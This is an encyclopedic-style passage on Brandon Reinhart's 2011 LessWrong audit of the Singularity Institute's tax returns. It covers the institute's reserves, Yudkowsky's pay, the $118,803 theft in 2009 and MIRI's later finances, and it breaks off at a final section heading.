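# "SIAI – An Examination" (2011): a donor's audit of the Singularity Institute and the dispute over funding it

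## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and how the audit came about

Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) is an essay on the finances of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Reinhart, a member of the web forum LessWrong, posted it there on 2 May 2011 after reading the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. He concluded that the charity managed its money well and that he should donate. Many commenters thanked him, and several said they now felt more confident about giving. Others drew less favourable conclusions about pay, a large theft and what the institute had produced. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013.

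Reinhart's examination was an audit only in a loose sense. He worked from public documents and a few conversations with people at the institute, without access to its ledgers, and by his own account he had never looked at a non-profit's tax return before.

### The institute and its work

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. On its early tax returns, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it described its purpose as developing safe, self-modifying general AI and fostering a research community around the subject. In 2010 it added the much wider aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology, so donors in 2011 were funding more than the attempt to build an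 AI that donors had backed in 2002.

Friendly AI was the institute's name for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. The institute worried that a program able to improve its own design might soon become more capable than its makers, and would then pursue whatever goals they had given it, including badly specified ones. The makers would therefore have to get the goals right beforehand, in a form that lasts as the program rewrites itself. The institute considered failure an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

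Yudkowsky was the institute's best-known thinker. Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a contributor's biography, lists him as a research fellow working on Friendly AI and credits him with a 2001 treatise on the subject. By early 2011 he was spending much of his time on other work. He was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, according to notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell's February interview with the institute's staff, now on the website of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2011). He also planned to attend a conference on general AI at Google, hoping to make the connections he would need to build a Friendly AI team "down the line". The institute therefore did not yet have such a team, though a commenter on Reinhart's essay described AI work by Yudkowsky and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, as separate from its other activities.

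Michael Vassar ran the organisation. He had helped arrange matching funds for a 2007 donation drive. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), he announced that he had left an online music-licensing firm he had founded to become the institute's president. He took over from Tyler Emerson, under whom the institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, started its conference and won the support of the investor Peter Thiel.

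That conference, the Singularity Summit, was the institute's most public activity. It was first held at Stanford in 2006, with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as partners, and by 2010 it had also been held in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post, recounts that Kurzweil served on the institute's board in varying capacities until 2010. The institute also put money into OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI that began in 2008 under the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. The institute lost interest in the project after Emerson left, and Goertzel gave up the post in 2010.

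From 2009, the Visiting Fellows Program brought in graduate and undergraduate students to write papers and talks. Jasen Murray was running it when he resigned at the end of summer 2011, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011).

For the summer of 2011 the institute wanted to try a more ambitious programme. *Rationality Boot Camp*, the announcement on LessWrong, offered ten weeks of training, six days a week, with room, board and airfare paid. The planned activities included betting at the right odds, meditation, drawing and making requests that one knows people will refuse. Several readers objected that ten weeks was far too long for an untested course, and one suggested trying a single week first. The institute soon announced a shorter version, partly because the rental of the premises included a spare week. *Mini-camp on Rationality,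 Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (24 April 2011) invited applicants to Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June, and 112 people applied for just over 20 places.

The mini-camp timetable had eight sessions on rationality, five on social effectiveness (including body language and fashion) and three on existential risk. The organisers reasoned that reducing the risk required more capable people, who could do research, pay for it or exert influence in other ways. One donor asked in the comments how graduates were supposed to reduce existential risk and whether there was a long-term plan. Another reader answered that people who benefited from the camp would at least be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what the institute would do with the new donations.

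Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In its review of that year, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. Reinhart was therefore writing for readers who mostly knew the institute's ideas already, on a site it had helped to create, where its staff could and did reply themselves. This made factual errors easy to catch, but it also meant that the opinions in the comments came from a group friendly to the institute.

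### What a tax return can show

Most tax-exempt charities in the United States, other than churches, must file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and let the public see it. On the full return, Form 990, a charity states its purpose, describes its main programmes, and reports its income by source, its spending by type, its assets and debts, and the pay of each officer and director. An expense table splits each type of spending between programmes, administration and fundraising. Since the form was redesigned for the 2008 tax year, it has included a governance section, where a charity must disclose any material diversion of its assets that it discovered during the year.

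Form 990-EZ is the short version for smaller organisations. It reports spending in a few lines and leaves out the three-way split and most of the governance section. The Singularity Institute filed the short form for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008, and the full form for 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. It probably returned to the short form in 2008, after several years of growth, because the IRS let charities with receipts of up to $1 million use it for that one year, to ease the change to the new Form 990. The spending figures for 2008 are therefore less detailed than those for 2007 and 2009.

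Even the full form can be hard to interpret. A charity may spread the cost of one activity over several headings, as the institute did with its 2007 Summit, and may list large sums only as "Other". The returns also become available late. In May 2011 the latest one Reinhart could get covered 2009, so he had no filed accounts for the sixteen months before he wrote. The form also doesn't show whether a charity's work succeeds, or what the charity would do with another thousand dollars. Reinhart wrote in his conclusion that "tax documents can only tell us so much."

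Charity evaluators had been making a stronger version of this point. Donors who looked at accounts tended to look for the overhead ratio, which compares a charity's spending on administration and fundraising with its spending on programmes. On 1 December 2009 five organisations that inform donors jointly urged them to stop. Their press release, reprinted as eJewishPhilanthropy's *The Worst (and Best) Way to Pick A Charity This Year*, called overhead ratios and executive salaries "useless for evaluating a nonprofit's impact". The groups argued that the ratio gives donors no information about the people a charity is trying to help, and that it discourages charities from paying for tools and expertise that would make them more effective. The rules for calculating it are also vague, and accounting experts estimated that 75% of charities miscalculated it. One of the five was Charity Navigator,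 which itself gave good scores for low overhead, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Five Charity-Evaluation Groups Mount Effort to Educate Americans About Smarter Giving* (2009) noted with some surprise. GiveWell was another, and its *The worst way to pick a charity* (2009) compared using the ratio to choosing a doctor by the percentage of revenue spent on medicine.

LessWrong readers had already seen the argument worked out in numbers. *Efficient Charity* (2010), an essay by a GiveWell volunteer, compared the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, with VillageReach, which improved vaccine supply in Mozambique. Make-A-Wish put 76% of its revenue into programmes and held Charity Navigator's highest rating, but it spent $203,865,550 on 13,471 wishes, or about $15,134 each. The essay estimated that VillageReach saved an infant's life for every $545. If VillageReach's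 staff embezzled 95% of its budget, the cost of saving a life would rise twentyfold to $10,900, which is still less than the cost of a wish. The $545 figure comes from a single pilot programme, but VillageReach would still come out ahead if the estimate were off by a fair amount.

The argument is harder to apply to the Singularity Institute. Nobody had a cost per life saved for research on Friendly AI, so a donor who gave up on financial ratios had no better number to use. Charity Navigator's president, Ken Berger, also said in the same press release that financial measures had their place. Pay and spending help show whether the people in charge are serving the cause or themselves, and a tax return is a reasonable place to start checking. Reinhart's essay is strongest on this narrower question. But when he treats falling officer pay as a sign that a charity is worth funding, he relies on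 the kind of evidence the evaluators had warned about.

### From Girl Scout cookies to the full post

The idea of reading the filings came from gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and regular LessWrong contributor. His *Girl Scouts & Good Corporate Governance* examines whether the rising price of Girl Scout cookies was funding a self-serving national headquarters. He wrote down what he expected before opening the Form 990, because a theory that can be made to fit any result afterwards is of little use. He wrote that a chief executive's salary above $300,000 would start to make him wonder, and that he would treat any movement of staff between the Girl Scouts and their two licensed bakers as a major red flag.

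The 2009 return showed that the chief executive received about $498,000 and that the organisation had a $17 million deficit. But he found no sign of a revolving door with the bakers, and the royalties that he took to be cookie money came to $8.1 million, less than a third of what members paid in dues. Headquarters might be bureaucratic and well paid, but cookies were not its main source of money. He admitted that he had fallen for a good story and that he did not understand parts of the form. When he later added the 2011 return, which showed a small surplus, he acknowledged that he might have blamed managers for the effects of the recession. The exercise shows that an amateur can learn a fair amount from these documents but can be misled by looking at a single year.

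Gwern announced the essay on LessWrong on 24 April 2011. In *Are Girl Scout Cookies Deliciously Evil?* (2011), he complained that people kept asking questions about the Singularity Institute that they could have answered from its filings, and he left reading those filings "as an exercise for the reader". A commenter, almost certainly Reinhart, soon replied with his first notes on the institute's returns. He had noticed the theft and the dependence on Thiel, and he asked whether LessWrong members could form a task force to write grant applications or sell software on the institute's behalf.

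The same proposals appear in Reinhart's *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the draft he posted in the forum's discussion section on 26 April, about 35 hours after gwern's announcement. (His own log says 25 April, presumably in his local time.) The draft was partly a plan for raising money and ended with a list of ways readers might bring in more, so Reinhart was thinking about how to help the institute before he had finished examining it.

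Reinhart asked readers to check his work. Yudkowsky pointed out the most serious error, which concerned his own pay. Michael Anissimov, who worked for the institute, supplied a list of donors he had compiled from thousands of PayPal records. gwern, who had skimmed the filings earlier, said nothing else in the draft struck him as wrong. Over the next two days Reinhart extended the tables back to 2002 and added more on officers and large donors. When a reader urged him to move the piece to the front page, he answered that he first wanted to finish his to-do list and get independent checks on a few points.

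The 2 May version, posted to LessWrong's main section, added an analysis of the Summit and a list of the institute's milestones. Reinhart deleted the draft, which had drawn 91 comments, then asked the site's administrators to restore it with a pointer to the new text. He kept editing after publication, and in December 2011 he added a note at the top promising an update with 2010 figures.

He only partly followed gwern's method. Near the end of the essay he lists what he had expected to find, including a salary of around $70,000 for Yudkowsky and a broad base of small donors, and says he was wrong about all of it. But he wrote these expectations down after seeing the data, so readers have to take his word for them.

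He disclosed that he had no affiliation with the institute and had not donated to it before he began writing, though he had already pledged to support the mini-camp. He also said that he had come to believe, while working on the document, that donating was valuable. "I cannot hide this belief in my writing," he told readers, adding that he wanted to inform their decision, not make it for them.

In the comments under the mini-camp announcement, he had pledged to pay for one participant's flight from within the continental United States. At first he thought of earmarking the money. After reading the returns, he dropped the condition because he thought the institute seemed to use its funds efficiently and would know better than he did where to spend them, and he gave $275. In the same comment he disclosed that he had applied for a place at the camp himself, which his list of disclaimers leaves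 out. The organisers had promised applicants an answer by Monday 2 May, the day the full essay appeared, so he wrote at least part of it while waiting for their decision. He was accepted and bought his own ticket.

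## The case for giving: what Reinhart found in the accounts

### Surpluses and thin reserves

Reinhart's first finding in *SIAI* was that the institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when he thought it was spending the surplus left over from 2007. Its savings, however, would not have covered another year at the current rate of spending. He suggested building up a full year's reserve so that losing a donor would not force cuts.

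ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in a public database of tax returns, lists net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010, after a surplus of $270,229 that year. The institute must therefore have begun 2010 with only about $170,000, or roughly three months of that year's spending.

Reinhart took the surpluses as a sign of skill. "Asset growth indicates that the SIAI is good at utilizing the funds," he wrote, adding that it did so without overspending. But in his April draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, he had noted that assets grew only until 2008 and would have started growing again in 2009 if not for a theft. He dropped that sentence, which implied that assets had not grown for two years, from the final version.

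The inference itself is also questionable, because money in the bank is money the charity has not yet used. It may have saved carefully, or it may have lacked projects to spend on. When GiveWell asked in February 2011 whether substantially more funding would lead to more activity, the institute's staff said they had no immediate plans for the extra money, according to notes on the Open Philanthropy site. They liked to keep a slight surplus for conferences and promising recruits, and they thought a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year. Those are fair reasons to hold a reserve, but they gave a donor in 2011 little idea of what another thousand dollars would achieve.

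The institute later disowned this interview. Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, appealed for donations on its behalf. In the comments, he objected that GiveWell had spoken to Jasen Murray, who ran a student programme and knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky replied that Michael Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that he had included corrections from both Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey. Murray may have been a poor choice of spokesman, but two senior people had the chance to correct his answer about funding.

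### Two discrepancies in the filings

Reinhart checked the returns with simple arithmetic. A charity's opening balance plus its surplus for the year should equal its closing balance, and the next return should open with the same figure. He found two places where the figures didn't match.

The first discrepancy was trivial. The 2004 return gave a closing balance of $32,445.76, but Reinhart calculated $32,450.41. He reported the difference as $4.86, but it is $4.65. The balance sheet on the same return repeated the wrong total, but the 2005 return opened with the right one, and he concluded that the error was a typo.

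The second discrepancy was large for a charity of this size. Reinhart calculated that the institute should have begun 2006 with $165,284, but it reported $95,105 on its return, $70,179 less. He looked for an item of about that size and found that the institute had estimated its program expenses at $72,000 on the 2005 return. He concluded that it had described these expenses in one part of the form without fully including them in the part that determines the balance. He wrote that "the money is not missing," because the later returns carried on from the lower figure as expected.

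This is plausible but not conclusive. The two sums differ by $1,821. The institute kept using the lower balance in its later returns, but it would have done the same if it had spent the $70,179 on something else. Reinhart asked in the draft for someone else to verify both errors, but he left the request out of the final version and cited no outside check.

The institute's recent audited accounts include notes of a kind Reinhart did not have, and these explain why two documents report different deficits for 2024. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports a deficit of $4,973,788, while its independently audited *Financial Statements* (2025) report $4,415,687, a difference of $558,101. The notes to the statements list $558,102 in gains on investments that MIRI still held. The audited accounts count these gains as income and the tax return's income figure leaves them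 out, which accounts for the difference to within a dollar.

### Large donors

Donations grew steadily and jumped in 2006, when large donors began to give more. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts totaled $323,000, most of that year's public support. Reinhart wanted a broader donor base. His draft had warned more bluntly that the institute would have to reduce its services if any major donor left.

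He also believed that the donor base was already broadening, but his evidence for this was weaker. For 2006 to 2009 he relied mainly on the 2009 return, which disclosed major gifts from several earlier years. He had no return for 2010, so he took names and amounts from the institute's donor page. People at the institute told him that 2010 had been its best year yet for both the amount given and the number of donors. His table also left out known gifts below $5,000, so it could not show whether small donors were becoming more important. In the comments, Louie Helm of the institute asked readers to help its Facebook fundraising page, then stuck at $9,606.01, reach $10,000, which was one sign that small donors weren't giving much.

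The 2010 return supports what he heard about the total. Income was $914,898, compared with the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey had reported to GiveWell for 2009. The ProPublica summary doesn't give the number of donors, so it can't confirm the other half of the claim. Murray told GiveWell that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year. If all of that arrived in 2010, Thiel provided a third of the year's donations.

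### Spending and officer pay

Reinhart thought the institute had spent less in 2009 than in 2008 and accomplished more, since it held a larger Summit and started the Visiting Fellows Program. He also found that total officer compensation peaked in 2006 and fell steadily afterward while donations rose. He inferred that managers were putting more of the money into programs and less into their own pay.

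However, total pay can also fall when an officer leaves, or joins halfway through the year, even if nobody has taken a cut. Reinhart knew this in April, when he wrote under the graph that it "needs further work to reflect the duration of officers' service." The May version omits this caveat, although the conclusion he drew from the graph became one of his main reasons for confidence.

Total executive compensation also depends on whom the charity counts as an executive. MIRI reported $1,312,328 for 2023 and $3,132,826 for 2024, but its total salary bill, including other staff, rose by less than 5%. Most of the increase probably came from moving employees from one line of the form to another. Executive compensation also rose from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011, so the decline Reinhart admired did not last. That rise isn't evidence of waste, since it too could reflect a change in who was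 counted.

### The Summit and the list of achievements

Reinhart covered the Singularity Summit in a separate section. The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. He also wrote that it first brought in money in 2007, without saying where the money came from. The Summit's costs grew every year, but its income kept pace.

In the draft, Reinhart described the Summit as "nearly breaking even", meaning it still lost a little. In the final essay, he reported that it had made a surplus in 2010. He had no tax return for that year, though the institute's staff had also told GiveWell in February that the Summit was slightly profitable. His expectation of a loss was about right for the years he could check, and he changed his mind because of information from the institute itself.

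He argued that because the conference paid for itself, donors got its benefits at no cost. Some of these were ordinary, such as future donors, contacts among researchers, and coverage in *TIME* and the *Guardian*. He also used Yudkowsky's idea of "future shock levels", which says that people are enthusiastic about ideas slightly beyond what they are used to but fear ideas far beyond it. Press coverage, he thought, would make the institute's concerns more familiar, so experts who had kept away for fear of looking foolish would be more willing to do the core research.

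Each step of this is believable, but his only evidence was attendance and press coverage, and he admitted that conferences are hard to evaluate. A conference that breaks even still takes up time that a small staff could have spent on research. One commenter, who had assumed that the Summits lost money, thought they were worth holding anyway because they spread interesting ideas about technology.

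Reinhart's other evidence of achievement was a list of milestones from 2005 to 2009. For 2009, it included five papers and five talks, with four of the talks given at the institute's own Summit. The list shows that the staff and fellows were active, but the quality of their work became a separate dispute.

### What he expected, and what he advised

Four things in the accounts surprised Reinhart. He had expected both the institute and its conference to lose money, and neither did. Yudkowsky's salary was only slightly higher than he had guessed. These three findings either improved his opinion of the institute or left him unworried. The fourth was bad news, because the institute had fewer small donors than he had expected and depended on a few rich people. He treated this as a problem to fix.

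Reinhart suggested that the institute save more, itemise its program expenses in greater detail, and tell supporters from time to time what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were working on. He also suggested that it consider moving somewhere cheaper, since researchers would probably have to accept low pay.

Commenters on both versions disagreed about the last suggestion. A critic argued that the institute did little software development, and that donors such as Thiel would keep giving wherever it was based. Another commenter replied that it would probably never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta. He compared it with the Wikimedia Foundation, which moved from Florida to San Francisco and began to receive multi-million-dollar gifts a year or two later. One example can't prove that location was the cause, but the institute depended on a few technology investors, and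 saving on rent wouldn't have been worth the risk of losing touch with them. MIRI is still in Berkeley, and in 2024 it spent $404,842 on premises, about 6% of its budget.

For donors who wanted to go further, Reinhart passed on next steps from a fellow member, John Salvatier:

- ask GiveWell for advice on analysing organisations;
- find out which research projects were under way and whether there was a plan for them;
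- ask what the institute would do at once if it had more money;
- work out how to check, in later years, whether the core research had been worth paying for.

These are better questions than the ones he had answered. A reader soon posted a link to GiveWell's February interview, which dealt with several of them. Another reader said the interview left them less hopeful about the institute.

Reinhart concluded that he should give more than he had pledged. At its strongest, his argument was that the institute had stayed solvent while adding programs, and that its conference covered its costs, so donations could go to other work. Its budget was also so small that a few hundred LessWrong readers could make a real difference to it, as they never could to a large charity. Few people outside their circle took the problem seriously, he argued, so nobody else was likely to step in if they failed to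 coordinate. He therefore urged donors to say publicly that they had given and why, and critics to write up their objections.

The point about size is good and doesn't depend on the details of the returns. But the argument assumes that the institute's work reduced existential risk, which no one could establish from the returns. One commenter thanked Reinhart for the overview but would rather have seen more analysis of whether the spending was useful. Another had reached a different conclusion from the same figures. Reinhart had shown that the institute was probably a safe place to send money, which is necessary to the case for giving but not sufficient.

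### The accounts since 2011

The update that Reinhart promised in December 2011 seems never to have appeared. Later that month a commenter on Louie's appeal said he was behind schedule, and *SIAI* still includes the promise. He remained interested, though, and in a later comment he announced a donation to MIRI and said he had been very impressed with its output that year, "to the extent I am able to be a judge."

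The returns he never got to are now public, and the table gives figures from ProPublica for selected years. The last column is net assets divided by the same year's spending.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 0.7 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 0.5 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 0.6 |
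| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 2.3 |

The institute reached Reinhart's target of a year's reserve in 2013 and has stayed above it since. Its own goal also grew, from raising enough each year to pay for the next (MIRI 2018) to holding at least two years' worth in reserve (MIRI 2025). But the totals overstate what it can spend freely. Of the $15.2 million it held at the end of 2024, donors had restricted $6.25 million, mostly by setting a date before which MIRI could not use the money. It had $8.7 million available within a year, enough for about 16 months.

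The Summit did not become the steady source of funds Reinhart had hoped for. Income from programs, which in 2010 meant the Summit, rose from $158,891 that year to $295,086 in 2012, then fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation. The 2010 surplus can't be confirmed from the summary figures because they leave out the Summit's costs, but a commenter who said he knew the finances wrote in December 2011 that the Summit generally broke even or made a little. Reinhart had warned that losing the Summit "would be a blow to ensuring a safe future." Fundraising didn't suffer, at least at first. Donations rose by about a third in 2013, though some of those donors may have discovered the institute at earlier Summits.

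Reinhart's worry about large donors has held up best. There was some early progress in the summer of 2011, when the Singularity Institute (2011) announced a $125,000 matching fund from 19 named backers, including Zahra, Cartmell and Salvatier. Thiel alone had given the same amount in 2007. In its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI received $589,248 from 251 donors, about a quarter of that year's contributions.

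Then the large gifts grew much faster than the small ones. Contributions in 2021 came to $25.8 million, more than the total for 2010 through 2019. MIRI ran no fundraiser for six years, and by 2024 donations had fallen to $595,907, which covered 9% of spending and was less than MIRI earned in interest and dividends. It made up the difference from its reserves, which were shrinking by several million dollars a year.

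In December 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, added $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz gave about 61% of the combined total, and the 350 donors gave 11%.

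## The dispute over pay and the 2009 theft

Donors reacted most sharply to two entries in the institute's 2009 return, Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay and a theft of $118,803. The theft was larger, but commenters on Reinhart's April draft wrote far more about the pay, at first because of a mistake.

### The $180,000 error

The first version of *SIAI Fundraising* implied that Yudkowsky had received about $180,000 in 2009. Reinhart had added together two figures from the tax return. The first was $95,550, in the table of officers' pay. The second was $83,934, in the section on program accomplishments, next to a description of the blog posts Yudkowsky had finished that year and the book he was making out of them. Reinhart took the second figure for a separate payment, but a charity reports the same money under both the person who receives it and the program it pays for, so the $83,934 was already part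 of the $95,550 salary.

One past donor called the news "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Another commenter thought $95,550 a little high and $180,000 "ludicrous", and calculated that 28 cents of each donated dollar in effect went to one man's salary. A third replied that this would be true only if the institute spent new money in the same proportions as old money, which it surely didn't. The reply looks right, since by Yudkowsky's account his pay was roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, while the institute's income rose by about 45% in 2010 alone.

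Yudkowsky wrote that he had received only his standard salary in 2009. Reinhart corrected the draft the same day and apologised, saying he would have caught the double counting if he had added up the program section. The donor withdrew the complaint as a false alarm. Yudkowsky said no apology was needed and jokingly awarded a point to everyone who had been surprised by the false figure. One reader had not been surprised, because they had always assumed that a charity with a small staff and a large income must pay high salaries. This assumption was one reason they had never donated, and they now gave $10, partly to penalise themselves for the bias.

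Even the $95,550 figure seemed too high to Yudkowsky. He recalled that Paychex, the payroll company, had put his January 2010 salary into the 2009 tax year. If so, the total covered thirteen monthly payments of exactly $7,350, and twelve months' pay was $88,200. Reinhart had calculated in the draft that Yudkowsky's pay rose by 7.8% in 2009, which implies about $88,600 for 2008. That is within $500 of the twelve-month figure, so the apparent rise almost certainly came from the extra month.

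Reinhart dropped *SIAI*'s 7.8% figure but kept a 20% rise in 2008, which would put the 2007 salary at about $74,000. He also said the 2010 return should be a month short, so on these figures it should list $80,850 for Yudkowsky. ProPublica's summary doesn't split that year's executive pay by person, so it doesn't show whether the return lists that amount.

### Whether the salary was fair

Reinhart defended the salary by comparing Yudkowsky with professional software developers, who he thought earned a fair amount more, though nobody had tested this. One commenter had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially strong programmer and thought Reinhart should have added "probably", but considered $95,000 reasonable if it kept Yudkowsky content. Another suggested comparing him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers. A reader speaking from experience said a hedge fund or bank would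 pay that much to someone who knew some mathematics. In the discussion of bargaining that followed, one participant noted that a programmer's wage matters only if Yudkowsky might leave to earn it.

Reinhart took the $95,550 from the form's column for wages, which is separate from its column for benefits. Some defenders argued that the figure overstated the salary because it included benefits and the employer's taxes. One of them assumed that salary was three-quarters of the total and estimated that it came to about $50,000 after tax, which was probably too low. The defenders made a stronger argument when they said that the San Francisco Bay Area was one of the most expensive places in the country to live.

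A harsher critic wanted the institute to employ Yudkowsky, and possibly Michael Vassar, half-time at half pay, and have them spend the rest of their working hours in jobs unrelated to futurism. An outside employer would then put a price on their skills. This critic worried that people in any organisation can build comfortable positions and argue for good pay while producing little. Donors who gave the institute money without conditions and got only occasional reports were badly placed to notice. Outside work might also sharpen Yudkowsky's ideas, or show his employers that he was "just a guy".

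Another commenter replied that such a test would measure the wrong thing, because the institute wasn't paying Yudkowsky to write commercial software and his market value as a programmer would be little evidence about his work on Friendly AI. If a bored chief executive worth millions a year took the job at half the salary, the commenter argued, the institute could hardly tell donors that it had made great progress in reducing AI risk. Others said that a person with two jobs cannot concentrate on a hard problem. The critic answered that people have to resume their work every morning anyway, so little would be lost by giving each job whole days, and that the institute would have about $40,000 to spend on making up the loss.

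The objection to the test is good, but the worry behind the test remains. If the work has no market price, donors have to trust the board to decide what it is worth, and in 2011 Yudkowsky and Vassar held two of the board's five seats. The other three belonged to major donors, who had good reason to care how the institute used their money. Reinhart had noted in the draft that the returns didn't show how the institute reviewed performance or adjusted salaries, but he left this out of the final essay. One commenter compared firing Yudkowsky to Nirvana firing Kurt Cobain, since most of the money and attention would follow him. That is a reason to keep him, but it also suggests that the board had little bargaining power.

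Moving somewhere cheaper would have let the institute pay less without reducing anyone's standard of living. When a reader half-jokingly suggested Thailand, another replied that the staff had to meet collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States, and that flights and jet lag would cancel out the savings. Someone else proposed moving the researchers and keeping a full-time networker in the Bay Area, but the reply was that splitting the staff would make it harder for them to work together. The argument for staying near donors was weaker for researchers than for fundraisers.

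One critic accepted for the sake of argument that the institute should stay, but still thought Yudkowsky should take less pay. Yudkowsky asked other people to give up a substantial part of their income because extra money could decide whether humanity survived. The critic argued that, by the same reasoning, money Yudkowsky didn't need should go towards hiring another researcher. The critic wanted him to make some visible sacrifice of the kind he urged on others, though not to live at subsistence level, and expected him to answer that a lower salary would make him less productive.

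In the comments on *SIAI – An Examination*, Yudkowsky replied that he was on the "critical path" for the institute's mission, meaning that delays to his work delayed the whole project. He said that with a smaller income he would have to spend time and energy on getting by, and that future civilisations would think it incredibly stupid to have saved money this way. One reader found this self-important. Another thought it followed from his advice to others, which was to work where they had a comparative advantage and give money where it did most good. For Yudkowsky, giving meant accepting a lower salary, up to the point where a further cut would make his work worse.

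That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't show that $88,200 was the right amount. A defender of the salary observed that a $10,000 cut would hurt Yudkowsky much more than it would help the institute. That sum was about 2% of the 2009 budget and wouldn't have paid for another researcher. The critics were probably right that he could have managed on somewhat less, but the saving would probably have made little difference, as the defenders said. The more important assumption was that his work was on the critical path, which donors couldn't check from a tax return.

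Vassar's pay drew the opposite complaint, that it was too low. He received about $52,000 as president, much less than the institute's best-known researcher. One commenter said that this wasn't much in New York, San Francisco "Or North Dakota, for that matter", and that programmers who had moved to San Francisco had advised him or her not to take a job there for less than $90,000. Another reader took the low salary as a sign that the institute was short of money, unless some other program was getting too much. The draft listed both men at 60 hours a week, while a commenter on the final essay cited 40 from the 2009 return.

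That gap has since widened. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, lists pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky, its chair and head researcher, $241,531 for chief executive Malo Bourgon, $236,614 for president Nate Soares and $195,717 for deputy chief executive Alexander Vermeer. According to ProPublica, Yudkowsky's pay rose gradually from $103,120 in 2014 to $188,233 in 2022, then tripled in 2023. His 2011 argument about the drawbacks of getting by on less would be hard to use to justify a salary of that size.

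### The theft and the demand for details

The institute reported that $118,803 had been stolen, about 22% of its 2009 budget, which Karnofsky (2012) gave as $541,080 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The loss was also equal to about 70% of the money the institute had left at the start of 2010. Reinhart covered the theft in two sentences, one giving the amount and the other saying that the institute was pursuing legal restitution. None of his four suggestions to the institute concerned its financial controls.

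Vassar had already told donors a little about the theft in a December 2009 email. One recipient remembered him writing that the institute had trusted someone who then took advantage of it. The legal action limited what he could say, but he invited questions. The accused was a contractor whose job required access to the accounts. An early police report put the loss at $51,000, so the institute apparently discovered the rest later.

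In the comments on *SIAI*, one reader asked for the civil complaint and, after learning that this was a criminal case, asked instead for the police report, the contractor's name and the contract. The reader questioned how publishing these could make it harder to get the money back. The reader suspected that the institute was keeping quiet because the theft was embarrassing, and thought the institute should be embarrassed, since an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from a very ordinary risk.

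Someone asked why failing to manage one kind of risk should embarrass people who worked on another. The reader replied that if the institute really was reducing existential risk, losing so much money must have increased that risk. The reader added that its leaders taught a way of thinking they said was useful in everyday life, and that a theft this large from a small charity very likely meant somebody had not been thinking well. I find no better answer in the thread.

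The point about everyday thinking was more damaging, because the institute was recruiting for a course in rationality at the time. The demand for the contractor's name was weaker, since publishing it before a trial could have been unfair to the accused. But the institute could have explained how it had changed its controls without discussing the case.

Another commenter worried more about stolen research than stolen money. The commenter argued that stealing code isn't much harder than stealing from a bank account, so donors should insist on protection against intruders and spies. They wanted that protection to match biosafety level 4, the standard laboratories use for the most dangerous pathogens. A reader who partly agreed wrote that, other things being equal, "one failure of internal controls is nontrivial evidence of future ones". But the reader added that the AI work was separate from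 the institute's other activities, and that people usually accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive.

A commenter with no tie to the institute was at least 95% confident that it guarded code more strictly than money, citing the procedures in an old document for would-be Friendly AI programmers. Others pointed out that the institute wasn't close to building a general AI, so it had little dangerous code to steal. This reply is the most convincing for 2011. Keeping the AI work separate would limit the damage from a careless bookkeeper, but nobody in the discussion could describe the safeguards in place. The theft was therefore better evidence of how the institute handled money than of how it would handle a dangerous discovery.

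### New controls and the outcome of the case

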